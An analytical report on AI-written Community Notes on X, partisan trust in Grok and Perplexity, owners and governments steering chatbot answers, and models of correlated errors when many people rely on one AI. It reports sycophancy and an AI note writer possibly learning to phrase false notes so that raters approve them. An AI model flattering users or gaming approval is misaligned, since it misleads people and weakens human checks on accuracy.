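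To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that each note on a post had the same raters and the same number of ratings. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. When they reran X's scoring algorithm, the AI's notes scored higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. They would also have appeared slightly more often (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could easily be chance. Both rates are low because discarding most of the ratings lowers every note's score.

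The method can't correct for the order in which people read the notes. Someone who has just read a good human note may find the AI's note more convincing, or may think it adds nothing.

Other comparisons suggest the two kinds of note are close to equal. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI's and 27.0% of the human ones appeared. People who rated both kinds on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When every post counts equally, the AI's note outscored the human one in only 46.4% of comparisons. Raters rejected 1.12% of the AI's notes and 4.13% of the human ones, which is the clearest difference between them.

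*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found a much larger advantage across all AI writers. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% of their notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. A real advantage there would help, because accurate notes on divisive subjects often stay hidden, but Purnell didn't compare notes on the same posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people write about whatever they like, so part of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts.

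### One system that writes half the notes

AI's share of the notes that appear has grown quickly. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, put it at about 11% in December 2025 and 18% in early January. Indicator also found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that appeared in the first three weeks of May. In June, according to Miller and colleagues, one system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. SpaceXAI built it and runs it through several accounts, so the eight accounts Indicator counted may not be independent of one another.

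The Community Writer works in four stages:

1. A model predicts which posts will end up with a note that raters find helpful, and drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three drafts each. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data to make it write notes that people will find helpful.
3. Further models reject drafts that raters probably won't like or that resemble recent failures. One of them compares images and video in the post with screenshots of the cited sources, to check that the sources really support the note.
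4. Once a published note has three ratings, another model starts predicting whether it will succeed. It uses the number of favorable and unfavorable ratings from each part of the viewpoint scale, and checks for new ones every minute. The system deletes notes that are likely to fail.

In June the longest list contained 682,889 posts. The first model kept 116,649 of them, and Grok wrote drafts for 76,787. After filtering, the system published notes on 8,981 posts, and its notes ended up appearing under 946.

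All this selection saves raters a lot of work. The Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared but received only 22% of all ratings. The drawback of deleting notes early is that the first few raters can get a note deleted before most others have seen it.

The 52% understates AI's role because it leaves out "collaborative notes", a feature X launched in February 2026. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes how Grok drafts a note when a user requests one, and contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. The system then decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement.

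### What the raters' veto can catch

The case for this arrangement is that people kept their veto and got many more notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, no person had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a visible note. Another 30% had no AI proposal, so people were still covering posts that AI writers missed. Most of the Community Writer's notes never appear, which means raters aren't simply approving whatever it writes.

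Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. This may often be true, but people might not have written notes on some of those posts anyway. On others, the AI may have discouraged people from writing a note by proposing one first. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else proposed a note.

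The case against this system is that the AI learns from the same people who are supposed to check it. Suppose an AI drafts 100 notes, 10 of them false. Raters on the left or the right would object to 8 of the false notes, but nobody would notice that the other 2 are false. If raters see all 100, they reject the 8 and approve 92. A filter that predicts their ratings perfectly would remove the 8 in advance, so the raters would approve everything they see. The approval rate would rise from 92% to 100%, but the same 2 false notes would still appear.

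So a high approval rate is weaker evidence of accuracy once an AI has selected notes for approval. The filter in this example is harmless and saves time. Training the AI that writes the notes to win approval is riskier, because it might learn to word a false note so that neither side objects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training models to be more persuasive made them less accurate. Community Notes raters reward good sources, which favors accuracy, but no published measurement shows which pressure is stronger.

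The check is also less independent than it looks, because Grok is used at several points in the process. It writes the Community Writer's drafts, and it found the evidence for Li and Bakker's separate system. In their data, 2.6% of human notes also linked to Grok. If Ruth and Carl both doubt a Community Writer note and ask Grok about it, they are asking much the same system that wrote it.

### Has anyone checked the notes' accuracy?

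The 97% accuracy figure for notes about COVID-19 comes from a study published before X allowed AI to write notes. There is no equivalent figure for AI-written notes, only partial substitutes.

One measure of accuracy is the raters' own opinion. Purnell found that, across all AI writers, raters called the note incorrect in 31.9% of unfavorable ratings, almost the same as the 31.6% for human notes. But this measure misses errors that raters don't notice.

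Li and Bakker also compared the quality of the linked sources, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which evaluates news outlets. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' 3.21, but the site had ratings for only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones. A note can cite a good source and still be wrong. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that cited ABC News but said an incident in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended. Trump was president at the time. Raters kept the note from appearing.

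CJR also describes a case in which the veto worked but the false claim still spread. In October 2025 the news channel MSNBC posted new footage of a large protest in Boston, and an AI account proposed a note wrongly saying that it was from 2017. The note never won approval, but contributors could see it while it was awaiting ratings, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz later deleted a post he had based on the claim. These examples come from spot checks, so they don't show how common such errors are.

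More evidence exists on Grok's public replies, which come from a related system but go through no vote. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that the replies matched human fact-checkers' verdicts less often than the fact-checkers matched each other (54.5% against 64.0%, on 100 posts). Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did better, and were not significantly worse than the fact-checkers. The Community Writer, with its extra research and filters, may do better still, but that is a guess. A useful audit would give fact-checkers a random sample of AI and human notes, including some that both sides had approved, without saying which ones the AI wrote.

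### Are people writing fewer notes?

People proposed fewer notes after Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025, but it's uncertain whether Grok was the reason. Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before the launch to project activity without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people use Grok instead, but say their data can't show that it caused the drop.

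A forecast based on only three months of data could easily be wrong, and other things may have changed at the same time. Indicator found that the number of contributors fell worldwide in 2025, but the number writing notes in Japanese grew by 8%. Grok and Community Notes also mostly deal with different posts. *Asking Grok* (2026) found limited overlap between them, and in *Fact-check?*, 84.4% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about had no proposed note. If nobody would have written a note on a post anyway, people can't have been using Grok as a substitute for one.

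AI note writers are a separate possible cause, though at first they didn't seem to drive people away. Purnell found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline, while AI notes rose from 93 a month to about 8,000. (The lowest human figure was for March, an incomplete month.) But AI writers produced at most 13% of proposed notes in any of those months, whereas by June the Community Writer alone produced 41%.

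Later figures, however, suggest that fewer human notes are appearing. For every 100 notes that appeared per day just before the first AI writer arrived, about 186 appeared a year later. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, everyone else wrote only about 89, including some from other AI writers. By this rough estimate, the number of human notes that appear has fallen by at least a tenth. People may be writing less, or AI notes may be appearing where human ones would have.

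Human writers matter because raters can reject a bad note but can't vote for one that nobody has written. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports Renault and colleagues' finding that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. An AI writer that makes the same mistake won't propose a note, so raters will have nothing to vote on unless a human writes one.

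People filled some of the gaps left by Li and Bakker's system. Of the posts it skipped as not needing a note, 38.6% later received a human note, and 7.8% received one that both sides approved. Of those it skipped for lack of evidence, 12.2% later received an approved human note. In each group, only about 2% of the posts received an approved note from another AI system.

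## Do opposing groups use and trust the same AI?

Republicans and Democrats use many of the same AI systems, but they tend to prefer different ones and don't trust them equally. On X, Republicans favor Grok and Democrats favor Perplexity, an AI search service whose bot also answers questions under posts. When both bots have checked a post, their verdicts match about half the time and are opposite about one time in seven. The companies that own these systems can change the answers, and governments have started pressing them to do so.

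### The case that chatbots bring people together

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes between media that push people's pictures of reality apart and media that pull them together. The printing press pushed people apart because it spread Protestant ideas and let readers compare texts that contradicted each other. American network television pulled them together. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinnertime were tuned to the news on ABC, NBC or CBS. With only three channels, none gained much by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources.

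Matthews thinks language models resemble the networks. Developers train them on very similar text, and a model behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it instructions or background. His example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote that she had "tried to run people over". When users asked Grok about the video, it answered that she hadn't. Matthews found that other leading models gave similar answers.

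The comparison also covers the networks' faults. Their viewers shared a picture of the world, but it left out some views that later became widely accepted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble.

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams makes the stronger claim that language models shift influence from popular opinion back to experts. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as calling them "a technocratising force". His main reason is that AI companies sell competence, whereas a social media company loses nothing when a false post attracts attention. A law firm won't pay for a model that misreports case law, as Vox points out,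 and it's hard to make a model inaccurate about politics while keeping it accurate about everything else.

Williams also thinks chatbots are better than human experts at getting people to listen. According to the news site Hvylya, he argues that they never get tired or frustrated and that conceding a point to one doesn't threaten anyone's status. This fits the debunking experiments, although those tested AI instructed to change people's minds.

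Both writers admit that they are speculating. Williams expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media would. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more doubtful, and predicts that most people will still consume little political news however widely AI spreads.

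### What the *Financial Times* analysis measured

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), Burn-Murdoch tried to test the title's claim using tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He found that conversations with OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged people toward the center-left, while Grok nudged them toward the center-right. All four moved committed partisans on both sides away from the extremes, and their responses almost never supported conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines.

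But this analysis simulated changes of opinion instead of measuring them in real people, as organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains in a critique for UnHerd (2026). Language models played the users, and half of them had instructions on what to believe, based on the survey. After each conversation, Burn-Murdoch estimated the user's new opinion as a weighted average of the original position (80%) and the chatbot's (20%).

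To see what this formula does, put opinions on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). Suppose Ruth is at 20, Carl is at 80, and both use a chatbot whose answers sit at 45:

- Ruth moves to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25.
- Carl moves to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45 = 73.

The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. It would shrink by the same fifth whatever position the chatbot took, as long as both got the same answer, so the assumed 20% determines the size of the effect. Rosen-Birch argues that the study behind this assumption doesn't justify it, because it tested AI models instructed to persuade people. He also doubts that a language model can stand in for a person whom another model is trying to persuade.

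The gap shrinks only if the chatbots' answers to Ruth and Carl are closer together than Ruth and Carl are. Burn-Murdoch found that this was true on average, even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The analysis also suggests that using different chatbots needn't matter much. If Carl used one whose answers were at 55 instead of 45, he would move to 75, and the gap would be 50 points instead of 48. But if Ruth's chatbot were at 20 and Carl's at 80, the gap wouldn't shrink at all.

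### Grok for Republicans, Perplexity for Democrats

The best evidence on real use comes from Renault and colleagues, who collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. (*Fact-check?* cites a slightly lower count of requests, probably from an earlier version of the same study.)

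In a summary on social media, David Rand, a co-author of the study, reported that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. The split is partial. If X had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, about 61% of Grok's partisan users would be Republicans and about 54% of Perplexity's would be Democrats.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false, and on the remaining third or so they differed less sharply. Vox takes these figures as support for the convergence thesis because flat contradictions were rare. But if Ruth asked Perplexity and Carl asked Grok about the same seven posts, they could expect opposite answers on about one of them, and they would probably argue about that one.

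Human fact-checkers often disagree too, so some of the disagreement between the bots probably comes from posts that are hard to judge. People may also be more likely to ask a second bot when the first answer surprised them, which would make the bots seem to disagree more often than they do.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks from the bots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they learned it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Rand adds that trust in Grok is highly polarized, and sees the first sign of a future in which different political groups rely on different AIs to settle what is true.

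Most people on X don't seem to rely heavily on either bot. In *Asking Grok*, 76.8% of users had asked Grok something only once in the first three months after its launch on the platform. This overstates the share of one-time users, because the researchers sampled exchanges at random and would have missed many repeat requests. About 38% of the exchanges were about politics and 36% about entertainment. These figures don't cover people who ask chatbots questions in private, where researchers can't see them.

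### Does a partisan label stop corrections from working?

People prefer an AI that leans their way, but they accept corrections from one that doesn't. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants saw examples of the outlets each would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

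In one experiment, 293 Americans chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the chatbot that leaned the other way, compared with about a ninth of liberals.

In the other experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, one after the other. All participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each headline, before and after asking a chatbot about it. The table shows the average change.

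| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | People used both chatbots | People chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. They had no detectable effect on how much people's trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines that favored the other party, trust rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant, but only among the people who used both. A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline as much as a correct verdict raised it.

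These results suggest that Ruth and Carl could use rival chatbots and still end up with similar beliefs if the chatbots mostly reached the same verdicts, as they did here. Both chatbots had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and in each experiment both correctly labeled at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones. An owner who wanted a more partisan chatbot could drop the requirement to consult fact-checking sites.

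Grok's name split the parties, while a list of partisan news outlets hardly did. One possible reason is that Grok has a famous owner and a public reputation, which the experimental chatbots lacked. Another is that the participants in He and colleagues' study had just read the chatbot's explanation and could question it.

In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning about ChatGPT's bias made it less persuasive, which supports the idea that reputation matters. Even a milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Of the participants who saw the stronger warning, only 22% completely abandoned their economic misconception, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. Those who saw the stronger warning were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their political views. If many people reacted this way, they would miss later corrections as well.

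DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. But most people in this group had no strong opinion, so ChatGPT's partisan reputation may still be forming. Democrats have their own reasons for suspicion, including donations by AI companies and their executives, which helped inspire a left-wing campaign to quit ChatGPT.

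People's impressions of AI systems' answers don't match the systems' reputations. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of models released by late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of all. Even Democrats thought almost every model leaned left on them. So Republicans on X seem to favor the bot whose answers the public saw as furthest from Republican views.

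Republicans don't seem to object to AI fact-checkers in general. In September 2025, Isolde Hegemann ran an experiment with 1,450 Republicans at the London School of Economics. Fact-checks made them less likely to engage with false posts, especially when AI did the checking, according to the school's politics blog (USAPP, 2025). *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which both parties saw a left-leaning bias in AI models, but more people trusted the models' answers when researchers prompted them to be neutral. A developer could therefore gain trust from one side without necessarily losing it from the other.

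### Does everyone get the same answer?

The best-known reason users of the same AI get different answers is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Vox notes that models often move closer to a user's views over long conversations, even though AI companies have tried to prevent it. Sycophancy is Matthews's biggest doubt about his own theory, though he suspects that extreme cases affect a minority of users who have given the model a lot of context.

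The evidence on politics is mixed. In Burn-Murdoch's analysis, sycophancy didn't cancel the pull toward the political center. But his users were simulated, and a test of separate conversations can't show what happens to someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year.

Users can also get a different response by persisting. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. When a chatbot declined to pick an answer, they repeated the instruction up to five times. Nearly all answered after one or two reminders. Only Google's Gemini consistently refused, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused often and sometimes said it was choosing arbitrarily.

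Suppose Ruth asks once whether the country should admit more immigrants and gets a list of arguments on both sides, while Carl insists on an answer and gets one. They could then disagree about whether the chatbot takes sides, and each would have evidence. The researchers pressed for any answer, not a particular one, so this isn't sycophancy.

Sometimes the answers differ for no clear reason. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies during the fighting in June 2025, and Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Grok gave conflicting answers about the same AI-generated video of an airport, placing it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran in some replies. He et al., by contrast, found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, even though participants wrote their own questions. Those chatbots followed a strict procedure and could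 often draw on a published fact-check, which usually doesn't exist for a video from an ongoing war.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel expect advertising to make answers diverge further. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company that earns more when people stay longer will gradually make design choices that keep them there, even if no advertiser alters an answer, and that people like hearing that they're right. They argue that Facebook's feed became divisive in this way without anyone intending it.

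This is a good objection to Williams's commercial argument, which assumes that customers pay for accuracy. Businesses mostly do, but someone using a free chatbot to complain about the other party may not, and the same company can serve both. However, Brady and Finkel are forecasting from the history of social media, and they offer no measurements showing that ChatGPT's political answers changed after the advertisements arrived.

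### How an owner can change the answers

An owner can change a shared source for everyone at once, and Musk has done so in public. In 2025 Grok told users there was no evidence for Musk's claim that the left is murderously violent. According to Fast Company (2025), he called this a "major fail", complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it.

Brookings reports that in July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered low birth rates. Brookings also cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved to the right between May and July.

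Changes like these can go badly wrong. Also in July 2025, an update meant to make Grok less politically correct led it to post antisemitic and extremist messages and call itself "MechaHitler". The company reversed the changes, apologized and deleted the posts, according to Hvylya. Williams takes this as evidence that it's hard to push a capable model toward an ideology without obviously breaking it.

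Brookings' quizzes give this view some support. The table compares Grok with two chatbots that conservative social media companies offer.

| Chatbot | How its owner steered it | Result on the quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Extra training | Strongly conservative on both, but inconsistent on 42.5% of questions |
| Truth Search (Truth Social) | Mostly a short list of conservative sources | Left of center on both |
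| Grok (xAI) | Repeated changes, probably through extra training | Further right than before on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |

Arya also garbled some answers, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Truth Search runs on Perplexity's technology, and changing the sources it cited hardly affected its conclusions. But quizzes are a crude measure of a chatbot's politics, because few people ask a chatbot to fill one in.

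Subtler steering may be easier. He and colleagues gave a chatbot a recognizable political slant with a written instruction and a list of permitted outlets, and the right-leaning version was only slightly less accurate than the left-leaning one. A model that gets its facts right but chooses which ones to mention may keep customers that a model promoting obvious nonsense would lose.

Grok writes Musk's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. On both sites, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the author seemed, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's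 voice therefore differs more between the two parties than Wikipedia's does. It doesn't simply favor Musk's candidates, since Republicans whose races had received money from his political action committee got no extra slant.

Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament also tended to cite a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). Williams still considers Grokipedia fairly reliable, at least compared with Musk's own posts.

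Grok has continued to contradict its owner's political side, which is the best reply to the fear that an owner will control a shared AI's answers. In Renault and colleagues' data, both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and ordinary people judging posts. Users of both parties also asked for more checks on Republicans' posts than on Democrats'.

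This rules out Musk having made Grok reliably produce answers that defended Republicans by September 2025. A smaller bias is still possible, since a tilt toward Republicans could have narrowed the difference between the parties without reversing it. The figures also combine the months before and after the July changes.

Roper's more general objection to Williams is that language models, if they return influence to experts, do so only through a few companies. These companies decide how the expert view reaches the public and have little interest in challenging people in power. The television networks were in a similar position, but anyone could see what they broadcast, whereas Ruth and Carl may never find out if a chatbot's owner changes how it answers them.

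### Pressure from governments

A government can influence an AI without owning it or banning anything, because it's a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Brookings explains that the order limits federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". But its examples of ideological bias include ideas associated with the left, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. In December 2025 the government planned to require its AI suppliers to measure their models' political bias, according to a Reuters report that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite.

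There was little sign in 2025 that this pressure had worked. Brookings compared its results with those of earlier tests and found that Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had clearly moved to the right. But Brookings ran its test only months after the order and before the planned measurement rule.

There is a reasonable case for requiring a neutral AI, since people in both parties see a left-leaning bias in AI and say they trust neutral answers more, but one side would be defining neutrality. If a chatbot changed its answer about racism because of the order, Carl might see the change as a correction and trust the answer more, while Ruth might see it as censorship and trust it less. Brookings found no industry-wide test of political bias that outsiders could use to check a chatbot's neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic have developed their own tests, but neither has explained its test fully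 enough for others to judge whether it measures the right thing.

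## Why can a shared source make everyone wrong together?

Even an AI that no owner or government had biased would make mistakes, and people who relied on it would tend to make the same ones. These shared errors wouldn't cancel out in a vote or compromise, or come to light through disagreement, as some errors do when people get their information from different places. But a good source also makes each person more accurate, so individuals can become better informed while the group's combined judgment gets worse. Whether that happens depends largely on whether the two sides' errors would otherwise have canceled out.

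Most of the arguments about this are mathematical. They show what follows from certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold.

### How many independent opinions is a crowd worth?

Suppose *n* people estimate the share of US residents born abroad, and their errors average out to zero in the long run. Each person's error has variance *s*², which is its average squared size. The errors of any two people have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates then has this error variance:

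*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If *r* is 0, this is *s*²/*n*, so a larger crowd is always better. If *r* is 1, it is *s*², so the crowd is no better than one person.

Dividing *s*² by this result gives the effective number of sources, meaning how many fully independent sources would be as informative as the crowd:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
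|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation *r* of 0.2, a thousand people count as about five independent ones. Adding a million more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, mainly for normally distributed errors, and found them "remarkably low".

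People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their votes independent, since they may have seen the same misleading evidence. If one voter gets the answer wrong, it becomes more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that others got it wrong too.

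In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) calculated how much copying produces a given correlation between votes when one answer is right and the other wrong. Each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment, and the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters. Two votes are linked only when both people copy, so the correlation between them is the square of the copying probability. A correlation of 0.2 therefore requires each voter to copy the leader about 45% of the time.

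So if everyone took an AI's answer 45% of the time, the correlation would be about 0.2, and the whole country would count as about five sources. If they took it 10% of the time, the country would count as about 100, which is far better but still very few for a country.

### The lost alarm

Disagreement is useful because it shows people where to look for mistakes. Suppose Ruth's side and Carl's side each judge the same 1,000 claims as true or false, and each side gets 10% of them wrong. The table shows how the results depend on the correlation between their errors.

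| How the sides' errors are related | Both wrong | One wrong, so they disagree | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 28 | 144 | 828 |
| Both copy one source | 100 | 0 | 900 |

If two sides each get 10% of the claims wrong and their errors are independent, they disagree about 18% of the claims, and each disagreement marks a claim that one side has wrong. Both sides are wrong about only 1% of the claims, and nobody would notice those errors. If both sides instead copy one source that gets 10% of the claims wrong, they share all of its errors and never disagree.

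Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence, as it did for notes that both sides approved. When the two sides agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent and 10% of the time if they copy one source.

A more accurate source doesn't fully solve the problem. If the source were wrong about only 5% of the claims, each side would make half as many errors as before, but they would share 50 unnoticed errors instead of 10. To keep that number at 10, the source would have to be wrong about only 1% of the claims.

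On the other hand, disagreement is useful only if it leads somebody to check the disputed claims. If Ruth and Carl argued about the 180 claims for years without checking any, each side would still be wrong about 100 claims, and they would be better off with the shared source, which was wrong about 50.

### Two biased groups and one source

Many political questions have numerical answers, so people can be wrong by different amounts and in opposite directions. In an invented example, the true answer to a question is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ruth's side thinks it is 70 on average, and Carl's side thinks it is 30. The sides are large and equal in size, and individuals vary around their side's average with a standard deviation of 10.

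Everyone then consults the same AI and moves halfway toward its answer. Over many questions, the AI's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of an individual | 500 | 150 |
| Gap between the two sides | 40 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the error in the population's average | 0 | 5 |

An individual's squared error starts at 20² + 10² = 500, where 20 is the side's bias and 10 is the individual's own variation. Moving halfway toward the AI halves both but adds half of the AI's error, so the squared error falls to 10² + 5² + 5² = 150.

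Suppose the AI's estimate is 60. Ruth's side moves from 70 to 65 and Carl's from 30 to 45, so both sides are closer to the truth and to each other. But the population's average moves from 50, which was exactly right, to 55.

This loss matters only if something combines people's opinions, such as a referendum or a compromise halfway between two views. If Ruth and Carl each acted on their own beliefs, they would both be better off with the AI.

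The population's average was exactly right only because the two biases canceled out perfectly. Suppose instead that everyone also shares a bias of *m* points, perhaps because news coverage has led both sides to overestimate the answer. The AI's error has variance *t*², and people give its answer a weight of *w*. The squared error of the population's average was *m*² and is now, on average, (1 − *w*)²*m*² + *w*²*t*². Consulting the AI therefore improves the average if:

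*w* · *t*² < (2 − *w*) · *m*²

With a shared bias of 10 points and the other numbers as before, the squared error of the average falls from 100 to 50. The AI improves the average whenever the shared bias is more than about 5.8 points.

Groups of unequal size have the same effect as a shared bias. If Ruth's side made up 70% of the population, the average would start 8 points too high, and the AI would make it more accurate.

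### When everyone listens to one voice

People also learn from each other, which can spread an error or dilute it. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large population will reach the right answer through discussion. In their model, people start with independent estimates that are correct on average. In each round, each person adopts a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, without noticing when they hear the same information again.

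Under fairly mild conditions, everyone eventually reaches the same estimate, a weighted average of all the starting estimates. A person's influence is their weight in this average. Golub and Jackson proved that, as the population grows, the final estimate approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero.

Errors cancel out when everyone listens equally to everyone, but if everyone listens only to one person, they all adopt that person's error, however large the population is. A small group has a similar effect if it always gets at least some fixed share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) adds that giving more weight to popular sources makes it harder for a large population to reach the truth.

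Suppose people update their opinions in rounds, each time giving a shared AI's answer 10% weight and spreading the other 90% evenly across the population. The AI also updates, giving 50% weight to its previous answer and 50% to average public opinion. Its starting answer then makes up 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one-sixth, of the final consensus, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. If it starts 12 points off and everyone else's errors cancel out, everybody ends up 2 points off. If the AI never adjusts to public opinion, everyone eventually adopts its answer, even though they give it only 10% weight in each round.

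When a population fails Golub and Jackson's test, the remaining error may be large or small. The test also compares the AI with a crowd that would otherwise find the truth because its members start with independent, unbiased estimates. Republicans and Democrats arguing about immigration don't start with estimates like that.

Social influence can also improve a group's judgment. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves, in a similar model, that it does so if more accurate people have relatively more influence. An AI that knows more than most people should therefore have more influence than they do, though the model doesn't justify giving it all the influence.

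### When the AI learns from its users

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added a feedback loop to this kind of model. The AI trains on what people currently believe and gives them a summary, which then affects the beliefs it trains on next. The population has a majority and a minority, and people listen mostly to their own group.

Separation between the groups gives the majority too much influence even without an AI. A majority twice as large as the minority should have two-thirds of the influence, but in this model its share rises toward four-fifths as the groups become more separate. An AI that gives the majority more than four-fifths of the weight in its training data always makes the final estimate worse. Favoring the minority can correct the imbalance, but only when the separation is moderate.

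The speed of retraining also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for ways of weighting the two groups that would improve the final estimate across a wide range of conditions. They found a range of such weightings when the AI updates slowly but practically none when it updates quickly, because a fast-updating AI absorbs each group's distorted beliefs and returns them before other information can correct them.

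They also modeled separate AIs that each cover one topic and learn from the people with first-hand knowledge of it. These always improved learning, and replacing them with a single general AI made people less accurate on at least one topic.

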